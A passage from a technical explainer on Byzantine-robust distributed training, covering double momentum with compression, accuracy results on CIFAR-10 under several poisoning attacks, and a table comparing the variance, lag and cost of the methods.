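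The main theoretical gain depends on workers compressing what they send. Noise in a new gradient changes v_t by α times its size, but changes u_t by only α² times that size. The worker therefore has less new noise to send each round, and the compressor loses less. One compression term in the error bound is proportional to α⁴, rather than α² as in the single-momentum predecessor, which makes it 100 times smaller at α = 0.1. Halving α in a single average would make the term only four times smaller.

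Li and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 5,000 rounds with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. The double-momentum and single-momentum workers sent a tenth of the entries. A second version, Byz-VR-DM21, uses corrected momentum for the first average. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean, averaged over three seeds.

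| Data and attack | Single momentum | Double momentum | Corrected double momentum | Byz-VR-MARINA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even, *A Little Is Enough* | 64.1% | 64.9% | 68.1% | 42.7% |
| Even, inner-product manipulation | 64.6% | 63.9% | 67.4% | 42.8% |
| Even, flipped labels | 71.8% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| Uneven, *A Little Is Enough* | 20.5% | 56.3% | 54.3% | 43.3% |
| Uneven, inner-product manipulation | 25.9% | 56.3% | 57.4% | 25.9% |
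| Uneven, flipped labels | 65.0% | 57.7% | 59.1% | 57.6% |

Double momentum scored about the same as single momentum under the two time-coupled attacks when the data were evenly divided, and at least 30 points higher when they were unevenly divided. Under flipped labels it scored lower in both cases, by six points with evenly divided data. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than single momentum under all three attacks.

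Single and double momentum both used α = 0.1, so double momentum had half the variance and twice the delay. A fair test of the second average would also include a single average with α = 0.05. Lower variance probably does not explain the large gains on uneven data, because it brought no similar gain on even data and averaging over time cannot remove steady differences between workers. Compression may be responsible, because the attackers in these tests manipulated the compressed differences. A run without compression would help settle this.

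The corrected version did better on even data, but it needs twice as many gradients. The second average also brings back some of the lag that the correction removes from the first. Byz-DASHA-PAGE, another method that occasionally computes full gradients, was sometimes slightly more accurate than double momentum and came close to the corrected version.

### Costs and benefits side by side

For most neural networks, ordinary worker momentum is the starting point that requires the least computation, and larger batches are the first thing to add if attacks still do damage. Corrected momentum has better guarantees when single mini-batch gradients change smoothly, and full gradients are practical only for datasets small enough to go through repeatedly. The table uses the approximations for small α and steps of length s, and counts one mini-batch gradient as one unit of computation.

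| Method | Variance of an honest message | Lag | Gradient cost per round | Extra vectors stored per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch b times as large | σ²/b | None | b | 0 |
| Worker momentum | About ασ²/2 | Up to Ls/α | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected momentum | At most about ασ² + ℓ²s²/α | None on average | 2 | 2 |
| Dahan and Levy's method | At most σ̃²/t | None on average | 2 | 2 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA, uncompressed | At most ℓ²s², and zero in full-gradient rounds | None, but the server's errors last until the next full gradient | About 3 on average | 1 |
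| Double momentum | About ασ²/4 | Up to 2Ls/α | 1 | 2, or 3 with compression |
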